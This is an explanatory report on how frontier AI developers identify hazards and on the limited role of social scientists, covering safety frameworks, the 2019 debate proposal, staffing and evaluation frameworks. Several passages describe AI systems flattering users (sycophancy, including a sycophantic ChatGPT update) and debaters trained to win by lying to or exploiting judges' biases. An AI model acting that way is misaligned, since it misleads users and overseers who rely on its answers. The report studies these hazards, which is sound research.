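# Social and Behavioral Scientists in Finding the Hazards of Frontier AI

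## How AI developers look for hazards, and where human behavior comes in

Many frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, publish a safety framework. This policy sets out which severe risks the company tests for and what it will do if a model crosses a threshold. The best-known of these risks are technical, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Other hazards depend on how people respond to the model. A chatbot can talk someone into a bad decision or become the only thing a lonely person confides in, and a slight slant in its answers may matter only because millions of people read them.

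Social and behavioral scientists, among them psychologists, sociologists and political scientists, study such responses. People disagree about how much AI developers use these scientists and how much difference it makes. One complaint is that safety teams come mainly from engineering and machine learning, and so look for the failures that engineers know how to test. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) makes the related argument that most AI safety research tries to build a better model or benchmark, while disasters in other industries grew out of the whole arrangement of people, incentives and machines. Judging the complaint requires some knowledge of how developers draw up their lists of hazards.

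### Hazard, risk and the order of work

Safety engineers distinguish hazards from risks. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) gives the usual definitions: a hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity. A hazardous event is the occurrence that can cause the harm. For example, a bare high-voltage cable is a hazard, and somebody touching it is the hazardous event. In a chatbot, the hazard might be sycophancy, a tendency to please the user at the expense of the truth or the user's interest. The hazardous event would be the chatbot agreeing when a user asks it to approve his plan to stop taking his medication.

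Hazard identification is the step in which analysts write down what could go wrong, before they measure or fix anything. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) lists it as the second of five stages, after planning, which settles the scope and the criteria. Analysts then estimate likelihood and severity, compare the result with the criteria, and reduce the risk until it is acceptable. AI developers follow roughly this order but use different terms. They list possible harms and build a threat model for each one, which is a concrete account of who does what with the AI and how harm follows. They use these threat models to decide what to test. If the results look bad, they add safeguards, and then they decide whether to release the AI.

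Older industries have structured methods for listing hazards. In a hazard and operability study, a team goes through a system part by part with guidewords such as "more", "less" and "no", and asks what each deviation would cause. A fishbone analysis works back from a bad outcome to its possible causes. These methods were developed for systems with known parts and a fixed purpose. Ziosi and colleagues observe that they are harder to apply to a general-purpose model, whose behavior depends on its users, its tools and the products built on it. Published taxonomies of AI risks help fill gaps, though they can make a list look more complete than it is.

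The scope of a hazard search can exclude some hazards before anyone starts listing them. Feakins and colleagues discuss an influential proposal for AI safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to deploy. The proposal counts only catastrophes, meaning billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. This excludes sycophancy, even though it could do psychological harm to many people, one at a time. Feakins and colleagues ask who gets to set the scope, but leave the question open.

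### What Google discloses about its list

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) gives a fairly full public account of the process. Version 3.1, released in April, has one paragraph on risk identification (section 1.3.1), in which Google commits to considering a wide range of risks in light of a model's characteristics, capabilities, propensities (what it tends to do) and affordances (what its setting allows it to do, such as run code). The information Google draws on includes its internal risk taxonomies, its internal expertise and relevant external research.

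From this work, Google identified four domains where it expects severe or significant risks to be most likely. The first three are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation, which has a threshold that Google labels exploratory. The fourth combines AI that speeds up AI research with misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Google has written scenarios and set capability thresholds for each domain, and all the later steps depend on them. Evaluators test how close a model is to a threshold, the company applies safeguards if the model reaches it, assessors judge the remaining risk, and a governance body decides whether that risk is acceptable.

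Google considers a model that reaches none of the thresholds acceptable for further development and deployment, reasoning that it should lack the capabilities to contribute much to the severe scenarios. This reasoning applies only to scenarios somebody has written down. A hazard outside the four domains has no threshold, so it cannot hold up a release within this process. Google says it keeps looking for further domains and that its other safety practices deal with risks outside the framework, so other parts of the company may find a hazard the framework misses. Monitoring after release might also catch one, although the incidents Google singles out for monitoring are in domains it already tracks.

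Neither Section 1.3.1 nor the rest of the document names a discipline. The document mentions "internal and external experts as needed" at a later stage, when a model is approaching an existing threshold. Its closest reference to a profession is a line on governance that mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews. An outside reader therefore cannot tell who drew up the list. The lack of any mention of social scientists does not prove that Google left them out, just as the lack of any mention of virologists does not prove that it wrote its bioweapon scenarios without biologists.

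Some other developers are vague here too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades such documents, gave one developer 10 percent for its internal open-ended red teaming, in which a company's own testers probe a model for problems nobody has thought of yet. That developer had promised subject matter experts without specifying their subjects. Google's list of hazards is wider than most, though. In a table of about a dozen frameworks in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), only those of Google, the chipmaker NVIDIA and the Emirati company G42 include manipulation or persuasion. Ziosi and colleagues find that many company frameworks focus on what a model can do and are less systematic about the setting in which people use it.

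### Why it matters who makes the list

No one can check a list of hazards the way an engineer checks a bridge against its specification, because no one has a complete list to compare it with. Confidence in the list has to come from who wrote it, what method and sources they used, and how well it matches the incidents that later occur.

A hospital study offers some direct evidence that such lists are incomplete, which makes it hard to trust any single one. Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, ran two hazard workshops on the same day for the same London service, which looks after patients on the blood thinner warfarin. Each workshop had three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer, and no one attended both. One group spent two hours on a quick what-if method and found 61 risks. The other spent six hours on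 a more laborious technique and found 72. Less than half of either list appeared on the other, and neither had much in common with what earlier incident investigations and staff interviews had found. The groups differed in method, time and people, so the study cannot show which of these caused the gap. It also cannot show what a new discipline would add, because Potts and colleagues deliberately gave both groups the same mix of professions.

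Mixed teams can also miss hazards. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, checked the work of two multidisciplinary hospital teams that had listed what could go wrong with two antibiotics. Over three years, staff had filed 22 relevant incident reports. Nine described failures that neither team had listed, and seven of those were missed doses, an ordinary kind of failure. A senior doctor from outside the teams pointed out further omissions, including the check for allergies, but this outside review was limited because only three of the 56 colleagues approached commented. Shebl and colleagues concluded that such teams need sources of information beyond their own experience.

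Kroll and colleagues retell the story of a machine-learning model that allocated extra care to high-risk patients in the United States. Its developers used each patient's past health costs to estimate how sick the patient was. But Black patients spend far less on care than white patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underrated their needs. Although the developers were explicitly concerned about the risk of bias, they missed this hazard because recognizing it required a fact about American health care that they could not have learned by testing the code.

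*Provocation on Expertise in Social Impact Evaluations of Generative AI (and Beyond)* (Kahn and Kohli, 2024) describes a cash-aid program in Togo that used mobile phone records to decide who qualified. Privacy and development experts had worried about surveillance, consent and whether someone could re-identify people in the data, but villagers worried about what their spouses, households or neighbors might learn. The questions may explain part of the difference. Kahn first asked people to imagine uses of phone data and got blank stares, so she asked how they would feel if particular parties saw their data. Those parties included spouses and the village, but also the government and researchers, so it is less likely that the wording alone produced the answer. Social science contributed the fieldwork that drew out the villagers' concerns, including the recognition that the first question was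 a bad one.

This fits a general criticism in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) that experts are necessary, but their judgment is limited to their professional experience. For AI models specifically, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that a red team's make-up and instructions can significantly change which risks the exercise covers, and that finding no risks does not mean the risks are low. Some of the specialists surveyed for *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) wanted social scientists and economists to take part in risk assessment before development begins, though this is only informed opinion. None of these works makes the most useful comparison, between the list of hazards an engineering team makes alone and the list it makes after a psychologist joins.

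### Output, interaction, population

Hazards also differ in where an investigator has to look for them. Some are visible in the model's output, such as a wrong drug dosage or working instructions for a weapon. Others arise only in the interaction with a person. The text may look harmless but lead someone to harmful beliefs or actions, perhaps after months of reading. Still others appear only across a population, when many small effects add up or when institutions change in response.

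Misinformation can be a hazard of all three kinds. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) notes that checking whether a claim is true requires only the model's output, while learning whether people believe it requires a study with human participants. Learning how the claim then spreads requires looking at the wider system in which the model is used. Evaluation frameworks with three layers build on the same idea. An evaluator can learn little about belief or spread from a good score on accuracy. Weidinger and colleagues cite a count in which fewer than 6 percent of evaluations of generative AI up to December 2023 took human interaction into account, and fewer than 10 percent considered the broader context. Those figures are three years old, but they give an idea of where the field started.

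Researchers who study the second and third kinds often call their approach sociotechnical, meaning that they treat a system as the technology together with the people, organizations and institutions around it. In the safety engineering that Kroll and colleagues draw on, an accident can happen even when every component meets its specification, because of how the parts and the people interact. On that view, a model could pass all its tests and still be part of an unsafe system.

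The terms "persuasion" and "manipulation" also cause a lot of confusion. Persuasion is any influence that aims to change what a person believes or does, including honest argument. Manipulation is persuasion that works by bypassing or weakening the person's capacity to reason. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) uses persuasion as the umbrella term, and *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) builds on that work. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) argues that the "bypassing" criterion misses some manipulation and wrongly includes some innocent influence. It uses examples like a chatbot that guilt-trips someone into a donation, which is a standard case of manipulation, and ordinary testimony, which people often accept without conscious reasoning but which is hardly manipulative.

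Someone testing a model can measure persuasion by counting how many people change their minds, but to call the effect manipulation, they also need to know how the change came about. Honest persuasion is not automatically safe, since a sound argument can lead someone badly wrong if an important fact is missing.

### A chatbot for personal advice

Suppose people start asking a company's chatbot whether to leave a partner, take a job or confront a parent. Four specialists review the chatbot before the company releases the next version. Their questions overlap in practice, and an engineer could ask the psychologist's questions. A specialist's training mostly affects which question they think of first and whether they know how to answer it.

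A machine-learning engineer checks whether a model's advice is accurate and whether it changes when users hint at the answer they want. The first check tests for false information and the second for sycophancy. Both are largely visible in the output, so the engineer can write a thousand prompts, vary the hints and score the replies within a week.

A psychologist asks whether someone who consults the chatbot every night for two months becomes more or less able to make decisions alone, and whether it matters if the person was already lonely or depressed. The hazard is emotional dependence, along with the slow reinforcement of a mistaken belief. Each reply might pass the engineer's test, so the psychologist needs participants, a comparison group and time to find the problem.

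A sociologist may first ask about people who never use the product. If a wife asks a chatbot for advice about her marriage, what changes for her husband, and for the sister she used to call? Which users have nobody else to ask, and whose idea of a good family is the advice based on? The hazards here are weaker ties between people and a heavier burden on those with the fewest alternatives. Kahn and Kohli suspect that evaluators may need new categories for such shifts in relationships and communities. Interviews and household surveys can find these shifts, but a set of test prompts will not.

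Personal advice can affect public life, as when people ask a chatbot whether to join a strike, whether to report an employer, or whether voting is worth the trouble. A political scientist would ask who decides how the chatbot leans on such questions, and who outside the company could detect a change. The hazard is influence over public decisions for which nobody is accountable. If the lean altered the choice of one user in a thousand, it would alter ten thousand decisions among ten million users. Yet no single conversation would look odd, and an experiment with 500 participants would most likely include nobody whose choice had changed.

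## The 2019 call for social scientists in AI safety, and the claim that they are marginalized

In February 2019, OpenAI announced that it planned to hire social scientists to work full time on AI safety. Two of its researchers, Irving and Askell, gave the reasons in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019). They wanted psychologists to find out whether the people who help train an AI can tell a good answer from a bad one, not what a chatbot does to a lonely user. The paper's request is narrower than its title suggests to the many people who quote it as a general plea for social science.

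### Why training an AI raises questions about people

The paper is about alignment, the task of getting an AI to reliably do what people want. Human values are too complicated to write down as rules, so developers teach them by example. They ask people many questions about which action or answer is better, train a model to predict the replies, and then train the AI to score well according to that model. If the replies reflect poor judgment, the AI learns to satisfy that judgment.

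Irving and Askell expect many poor replies. People judge in haste and have biases. They may also lack the knowledge a question requires. For example, deciding whether an injury was malpractice takes knowledge of both medicine and law. Some problems need more thought than anyone can give them, and others have answers that vary between communities. Wording can also affect replies. OpenAI's announcement, *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019), mentions that people's judgments of how wrong an action is can change when the question includes the word "morally".

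One proposed remedy is debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a human judge picks the system that gave the most true and useful information. In the paper's example, one system recommends Bali for a vacation and the other recommends Alaska. The second objects that the traveler's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the first replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. After this exchange, a judge who knew nothing about passports can make a better choice.

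The systems are trained only to win, so the outcome depends on what persuades the judge. Lying is a bad strategy with a careful judge because the opponent will expose the lie, but if the judge likes to have his opinions confirmed, the best strategy may be to confirm them. Irving and Askell guessed that debate corrects the mistakes of judges above some threshold of ability and magnifies the mistakes of judges below it. They did not know which side of the threshold most people are on.

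AI systems in 2019 could not hold such a debate in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell proposed running it with people in every role. One debater tells the truth and the other lies. The experimenters, who know the right answer, count how often the judge believes the honest debater. The test is informative only if the debaters know more than the judge and the lie is plausible. The judge may also have to read a transcript, because a human liar's voice or hesitation could reveal the lie in a way that an AI's would not.

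OpenAI's researchers tried this informally. In one game, two debaters looked at a photograph of a cat or a dog and argued about which it was. The judge saw only the rectangles they drew on it and, at the end, one pixel that each debater chose. The honest debater usually won. But a judge could spoil the game by giving each debater 15 seconds to list details, since people find it hard to invent details that fast.

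In another trial, two debaters argued about theoretical computer science in front of a layperson, who believed the dishonest debater. The layperson had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater never noticed. In the next debate, the judge could ask questions throughout, and everyone who judged it picked the honest side.

These trials show why Irving and Askell wanted social scientists' help, though they do not treat the trials as data. They worried most that a training method would pass an experiment and later fail, perhaps because the human liars in the experiment were less skilled than a machine would be. Much of an experimental psychologist's training is in designing studies that avoid such errors.

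### Whom OpenAI wanted

In the announcement, OpenAI asked for people with experience in human cognition, behavior and ethics, and in the careful design of experiments. It listed experimental and social psychology, cognitive science, economics and political science, with neuroscience and law as related fields. Applicants would not need a background in machine learning. OpenAI researchers had already helped organize a workshop at a Stanford center for the behavioral sciences. Irving and Askell could not rule out that aligning a very advanced AI would require tens of thousands of people to make tens of millions of short judgments, and many social scientists to help them judge well.

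The work the paper proposed was narrow. It ends its case with seven research questions, all about judging: how well people judge by default, whether researchers can identify or train better judges, whether the skill carries over between subjects, which questions and debate formats suit people, and whether teams do better. None is about what the finished AI might do to the people who use it.

These social scientists would start work after the stage that safety engineers call hazard identification, because the paper had already identified the hazard, an AI that learns to exploit weaknesses in human judgment. Someone who spends a year watching judges fall for agreeable arguments might well discover sycophancy, but looking for new hazards was not part of the job.

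### Change careers, or widen the job

A later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do as much good as they can, warns readers not to take the paper's title literally. *Social scientists interested in AI safety should consider doing direct technical AI safety research* estimates that the paper's approach creates perhaps zero to two jobs a year, for top cognitive scientists who have doctorates and can program. The post's author had those qualifications and had run an experiment with thousands of participants. An applicant for one such job, at DeepMind, told the author that the early interviews covered neural networks and coding but not research on people, though this is a single secondhand account from several years ago.

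The post advises most social scientists who want to reduce the risks of AI to do something else: technical research if they can, or else governance, operations or recruiting others to the field. This career advice takes the existing jobs as given, so it shows that few employers were hiring, not that social science has little to offer. The author also found the 2019 work unappealing, because running people through a procedure designed for machines is not really about understanding people.

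Critics from the social sciences had noticed the same narrowness but argued that the job should be wider. Sloane and Moss (2019) cite Irving and Askell's paper in *AI's social sciences deficit* and observe that technologists increasingly turn to social scientists for help with ethics, safety or alignment. They argue that technologists would do better to use the full range of the social sciences, including qualitative methods such as interviews and fieldwork, which aim to learn how something happens and what it means to the people involved.

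The criticism fits the 2019 paper, which does not mention sociology or anthropology as fields to recruit from and proposes experiments throughout. But an experiment is the right way to learn how often a judge believes a liar, and interviews could not answer that question. The criticism is stronger if a developer expects the same staff to find hazards that nobody has named yet. Such a team could miss concerns like the one found in the fieldwork in Togo, where villagers worried about what their neighbors might learn from phone records.

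In *AI safety on whose terms?*, an editorial in *Science*, Lazar and Nelson (2023) object to the research agenda itself. Seth Lazar is a philosopher at the Australian National University, and Alondra Nelson is a sociologist who had been acting director of the White House science office. They wrote that AI companies were reportedly spending heavily on technical safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from current systems. They argued that the prevailing technical agenda could not answer critical questions and that only a sociotechnical approach could limit the dangers. On this view, OpenAI could not have met the objection by hiring psychologists to study debate judges.

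"Only" is a strong word for a one-page editorial, and Lazar himself sees a substantial role for engineers. At a workshop in November 2023, he called for deep technical work together with an equally robust understanding of society, according to Stanford HAI (2024), a university institute for AI research.

Oduro and Kneese (2024), in *AI Governance Needs Sociotechnical Expertise*, a policy brief from the research institute Data & Society, give more concrete examples. After two crashes of self-driving test cars, investigators found that both cars had appropriate safety features, but that the human operators rarely used them or did so hesitantly. In another example, members of a University of Washington group kept notes on their own use of generative AI over several months and found subtle prejudice against disabled people in some of the results. Oduro and Kneese want the US government to advertise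 jobs that require expertise in the humanities or social sciences but no technical skills.

The brief also describes such experts as "often marginalized within corporations". It traces social scientists in technology firms back to the late 1970s and lists Microsoft Research, Apple, Intel, Google and Meta among their employers. But it says that many of them work in ethics or responsible-AI teams at the edge of product development, where they face company-wide problems without the support to solve them. The evidence here is thin, just a discussion of burnout and one AI ethicist's remark that the field is not really open to the humanities.

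"Marginalized" can mean that developers employ few social scientists, consult them late, give them no power to stop a release, or want only those who work with numbers. A company could do any one of these without doing the others.

### How many there are

No frontier developer appears to publish a count of its safety staff by discipline. The best-known headcount of the field, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, counts 604 full-time-equivalent workers in technical AI safety and lists non-technical organizations separately. According to a reply beneath the analysis, most of the technical staff work on empirical topics such as alignment, jailbreaks and robustness. The analysis sorts organizations by the work they do, so it would not identify a psychologist at a technical organization or distinguish a sociologist from a lawyer at a non-technical one.

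Surveys do not fill the gap. *Expert Survey* (2025), which asked specialists to set priorities for research on AI reliability and security, found that its respondents' expertise leaned strongly toward machine learning and computer science. This matters because their opinions may steer funding, but the survey attracted technical people because its subject was technical. MATS Research, which prepares newcomers for careers in AI safety, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, again mainly about technical work.

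Author lists usually give employers, not training, so they don't show how many authors are social scientists. *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* (Curtis, Iyer and colleagues, 2025), for example, has authors from universities, nonprofits and a US government standards body. A study of co-authorship found that AI safety and AI ethics researchers seldom write together, but ethics is not the same as social science.

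The most specific figure is for Anthropic's Societal Impacts team, which studies how AI affects people and society. The Verge's *Anthropic's quest to study the negative effects of AI is under pressure* (December 2025) reported that the team had nine members in a company of more than 2,000, or less than half a percent. *It's their job to keep AI from destroying everything* (Field, 2025), a profile of the team, adds that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic's other big competitors had no direct equivalent.

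Even this figure counts everyone on the team, whatever their discipline. One member, Saffron Huang, has a degree in applied mathematics and computer science with minors in government and German, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute. Some of Anthropic's social scientists also work elsewhere in the company. In March 2026 Anthropic combined Societal Impacts, its economics researchers and the red team that probes its models' capabilities into the Anthropic Institute. It describes the institute's staff as machine learning engineers, economists and social scientists, but does not say how many of each there are. The founding hires include the economist Anton Korinek and a former professor of neural computation who leads the work on AI and the rule of law. The news site eWeek judged the institute closer to a policy intelligence unit than to a conventional safety team.

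Google DeepMind is harder to assess because no public figures show what its researchers trained in. They did propose one of the evaluation frameworks that cover human interaction and society as well as a model's output. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has a Human Influence team that works on persuasion, manipulation, sycophancy and people's relationships with AI. The institute said in a 2026 job advertisement that the team draws on computational social science and cognitive science, among other fields. Social scientists are probably a small minority of safety staff at the developers, but nobody outside the companies can give a figure.

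### When developers consult them

Developers do hire people from outside engineering to examine a model before release. Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) counted 32 openings at Anthropic in July for specialists in preventing misuse, including analysts for explosives, nuclear weapons, financial scams and cybercrime. An Anthropic spokesperson said such experts stress-test its systems before a model is released. OpenAI was advertising for a researcher in biological and chemical risks. These companies evidently accept that engineers need help with some hazards, although the hazards named in the job titles were already known.

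An Anthropic advertisement from four months earlier, *Research Scientist, Societal Impacts* (2026), is for someone who will observe how its chatbot Claude behaves and use the findings to improve the model. Much of that work can begin only once people are using Claude. If the two sets of advertisements are typical, specialists work on deliberate misuse before a model is released and on the effects of ordinary use afterward.

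One company's job listings are weak evidence for that conclusion. Work that comes late for one model can still be early for the next, and some effects can't be seen until millions of people have used a product. A list of each model's outside testers and their fields would be better evidence, but no developer seems to publish one.

### Whether they can stop a release

There is no public sign that a social scientist at any frontier developer can block a launch. Anthropic's team page, *Societal Impacts*, says that the company turns the team's findings into changes in Claude's behavior, new evaluations and product improvements, but it does not mention delaying or canceling a release. A published summary of a podcast episode about the team, Decoder's *The tiny team trying to keep AI from destroying everything* (2025), says that the team struggles to get its findings to shape products directly.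 At OpenAI, managers released a sycophantic ChatGPT update in 2025 even though some testers had said that the model felt slightly off.

But engineers may not have a veto either. Within a process like Google's, a finding can hold up a release only if it concerns a hazard with a threshold, as a biologist's result about weapons does. Emotional dependence has no threshold, so a psychologist's finding about it cannot hold up a release. A good part of the psychologist's lack of power therefore comes from which hazards have thresholds, and a more senior job title would not change that.

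### Which methods developers want

Job advertisements support the complaint about numbers fairly well. Anthropic has called Societal Impacts "a technical research team". The March 2026 position paid $350,000 to $850,000 a year, which does not suggest that the company neglects the team. But it sought a background in machine learning, data science or another technical field, and treated experience in societal impacts research as a plus. At the UK institute, the advertisement for *Research Engineer - Societal Impacts* lists a specialization in social or political science as desirable, after web development and knowledge of machine learning, though that order is not surprising for an engineering job.

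Anthropic also does qualitative research, including a study in which nearly 81,000 users described what they want from AI and what they fear about it. A study that large presumably needs software to sort the answers, which makes it different from the fieldwork Sloane and Moss had in mind.

*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) provides the fullest evidence on attitudes, from a survey of 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviews with 17. Respondents rated how useful various methods would be for four risks, including skill erosion and human extinction. Researchers with a sociotechnical focus rated studies with human participants an estimated 0.74 points higher than alternatives such as automated benchmarks. This preference was 0.32 points smaller among technical researchers, who still leaned toward human studies on these estimates, and 0.33 points smaller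 for future harms.

The survey found no significant preference for quantitative over qualitative work, but the interviews revealed a bias toward quantitative work. One technical researcher suspected that qualitative evidence is easier to manipulate, and several people said that randomized trials of how much AI improves human performance were the favored kind of human study. A doctoral student described having to "shoehorn in" social questions while making the thesis look like ordinary AI research, because the supervisor cared only about benchmarks.

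The respondents saw practical obstacles as a bigger barrier to human research than doubts about its value. On a scale from 0 to 4, they rated lack of time at 2.6, lack of money at 2.3, and concerns about usefulness or robustness at 1.2. One interviewee gave up a $300,000 study after losing a grant, while another estimated that a typical computational paper costs under $1,000.

Frontier developers can afford $300,000, so time is the more plausible obstacle for them. The only interviewee who worked in industry said that developers update their models so often that they cannot always test them with human participants. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that they reached too few people in industry. They recruited mainly through one conference, and about 70 percent of the respondents worked in academia, so the best survey of attitudes to human research is least informative about the companies that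 build the models.

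## Two frameworks for evaluating social risks

Researchers at Google DeepMind and a second group, mostly at Microsoft Research, have each proposed a framework for testing an AI's effects on people. The DeepMind framework guides evaluators on where to look for harm. The second borrows a method from political science for checking that a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Evaluation normally starts after somebody has named a hazard, but both frameworks can also reveal hazards that nobody had listed.

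### Three layers of context

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) takes its main idea from system safety, a kind of engineering that studies how components and people interact. Kroll and colleagues also draw on this field. Before system safety, engineers in industries that handled hazardous materials examined each component separately and judged the whole system by the sum of these assessments.

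Applied to AI, system safety means that context determines whether a capability causes harm. A model's ability to write a realistic report of an explosion is useful to a novelist, but the same report could start a panic if someone posts it as news. Evaluators can't tell these cases apart by testing the model alone. Weidinger and colleagues propose examining each risk at three layers, each of which includes more context than the last.

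The capability layer covers the AI system and its technical parts, such as its output, training data and filters. Evaluators use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, or ask people to rate the output or attack the system. At the human interaction layer, they study the system's users through experiments, interviews or records of real use. The systemic impact layer covers effects on society, the economy and the natural environment, and its methods include pilot releases, impact assessments and forecasts.

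Evaluators don't have to work through these layers in order. An economist can use a comparable technology to forecast a model's effect on jobs before a company has trained the model. Findings at one layer can also prompt a search at another. If a product works worse for one group of users, evaluators might check whether that group also loses out in the wider economy.

### Misinformation at each layer

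The paper uses misinformation as its worked example. At the capability layer, evaluators can check the model's statements against Wikipedia or use a benchmark such as TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats false claims learned from human writing.

Factual accuracy is a poor guide to whether anyone will be misled. For example, a video of a cat scuba diving is false but misleads nobody. Weidinger and colleagues therefore suggest also measuring how realistic the output looks and whether it concerns a sensitive public matter, as a fake video of police brutality would just before an election. They would ask fact-checkers and journalists to help set the criteria, so even this layer needs some knowledge from outside engineering.

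At the interaction layer, evaluators can ask participants to tell real items from synthetic ones, or measure their opinions before and after exposure. Psychologists who study why people believe false claims have found that repetition and emotional appeals make belief more likely.

Some of this research suggests that labeling fake items can create a new hazard, because people may then put more trust in items without a label. Researchers call this the implied truth effect. Testing the labeling software would not reveal this problem, because it can occur even when the software works perfectly. As of 2023, researchers had not yet properly tested the effect with labels for AI-generated content.

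At the systemic layer, evaluators could track public trust in the news or how much synthetic content circulates. One study looked at places with different levels of access to an AI system and compared their activity on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. Weidinger and colleagues note that evaluators can anticipate harms to society before a release but can measure them only afterward.

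A single incident can involve all three layers. In May 2023, an AI-generated picture of an explosion at the Pentagon spread on Twitter. The picture was false, several news outlets reported it as real, and the US stock market briefly fell.

### What the 2023 survey found

The DeepMind team also collected the safety evaluations that it knew had been run on generative AI systems by October 10, 2023. *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI* (Weidinger and Isaac, 2023), which summarizes the results, puts 85.6 percent of them at the capability layer, 9.1 percent at the human interaction layer and 5.3 percent at the systemic layer. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* cites a count to December 2023 in which the two smaller shares are roughly reversed. Which layer researchers neglected most is therefore unclear, but capability tests made up the great majority in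 both counts.

The team called this shortage the context gap and also found gaps in coverage and in the media tested. Some harms had few evaluations or none. The team found 83 evaluations of unfair or offensive portrayals of social groups, but even there, 17 percent dealt with associations between binary gender and occupation, and none tested traits such as age, religion or disability. Of all the evaluations, 75 percent tested text, four evaluations tested audio, and none tested video.

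Rauh, Marchal and colleagues (2024), in *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*, extended the survey to mid-December 2023 with a more systematic search. They reviewed more than 200 evaluations and reported the same three gaps. They attributed the context gap partly to AI practitioners being used to automated benchmarks and preferring them. They also pointed out that without context, evaluators can measure only what somebody has already anticipated, so they miss other hazards.

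Both surveys counted each published test once, regardless of how often anyone ran it. A benchmark that every developer uses therefore counted the same as an experiment that nobody repeated. The imbalance in daily practice may have been larger than these figures suggest.

### Newer counts

The 2025 and 2026 surveys measure somewhat different things, so they cannot show whether the 2023 shares have changed. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examines 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 sources that appeared after release, mostly by outsiders. It covers seven subjects, including bias, privacy, environmental cost and the working conditions of the people who label data. It scores each report from 0, for no evaluation, to 3, for enough detail to understand the test and its result.

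Developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64. Part of this difference comes from the sampling, which included outside studies because they test one of these subjects and developers' reports because a model came out. The decline over time is harder to explain this way. Meta, for example, reported in detail on bias in its early models but mentioned such tests only vaguely for its most recent one. In a comparison of selected developers, Google averaged 1.30, OpenAI 0.74 and Anthropic 0.51.

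Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people from companies and nonprofits that develop models. One said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us." The same person said their company downplays bias in the current political climate. Ten people are too few to represent the industry, but their accounts fit the pattern in the reports.

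The study leaves out effects on users and society because these depend on how people use a model. A developer could therefore get full marks without testing its model on anyone.

Research papers also rarely study people. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a review of how well AI safety research addresses harm to Black communities, covers 2,182 papers from 2020 to 2025. About 1 percent of them study people, 0.8 percent use evidence from deployed systems, and 93.8 percent rely on automated measurements. The share that study people may be higher in AI research generally. *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (2024) cites a figure of about 9 percent for papers involving human data at two leading conferences, though "human data" is a looser category than a study of people.

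A newer benchmark, *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to the interaction layer. It tested ten frontier models in 48,540 conversations on 809 chatbot behaviors that help or harm users. Invited experts proposed some of the behaviors, and others came from existing benchmarks. The models showed the helpful behaviors in 68.7 percent of the relevant tests but avoided the harmful ones in only 53.1 percent. The conversations were designed to push the models toward failure, so these rates do not describe ordinary use.

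In every ImpactBench conversation, though, another AI model played the user. Weidinger and colleagues had written that evaluation at the interaction layer always requires human participants, and that simulated ones were not yet reliable enough. By that standard, ImpactBench is an elaborate capability test, because it measures how a chatbot treats a person in trouble, but not what happens to that person afterward. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues accept that evaluators must eventually connect the chatbot's behavior to measured effects on people.

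### Turning a concept into a score

More studies with people would not help much if they measured the wrong thing. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that evaluating generative AI is a "social science measurement challenge". Social scientists have spent more than fifty years measuring concepts, such as ideology and democracy, that nobody can observe directly and whose meaning people dispute. Many concepts in AI safety are of this kind.

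The framework adapts one that the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier published in 2001, and it has four levels. The background concept is everything that people mean by a term. The systematized concept is one explicit definition, which states what signs to look for and how to combine them. The measurement instruments are tools such as questionnaires, instructions for annotators or software that sorts text. The measurements are the scores these tools produce.

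AI researchers often skip the second level. In an earlier version of the argument, *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and Pangakis (2024) write that researchers appear to "jump straight" from the background concept to the instrument. Two well-known benchmarks for stereotypes, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, gave only general definitions and left paid online workers to decide, for example, whether a true generalization about a group counts as a stereotype. Weidinger and colleagues mention another odd result of loose definitions, a test of harmful stereotyping that included the word pair "Norwegian" and "salmon".

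### Emotional dependence: four users, two definitions

Emotional dependence on a chatbot shows why the second level matters. The DeepMind taxonomy of harms lists it with material dependence under "overreliance", but its only example is the loss of skills. Anyone who wants to measure emotional dependence must therefore define it first.

The background concept of dependence is broad. People might call a user dependent for talking to a chatbot every night, panicking when the service goes down, being unable to make a decision without it, or no longer calling friends. A clinician might think first of addiction, while a sociologist might think first of people who have nobody else to talk to.

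Suppose a company considers two systematized concepts of dependence. Under the distress definition, a user is dependent if being without the chatbot upsets them and they try to use it less but fail. Under the displacement definition, a user is dependent if the chatbot has taken over emotional support that other people used to provide. Both definitions are reasonable, and a user could meet either one without meeting the other.

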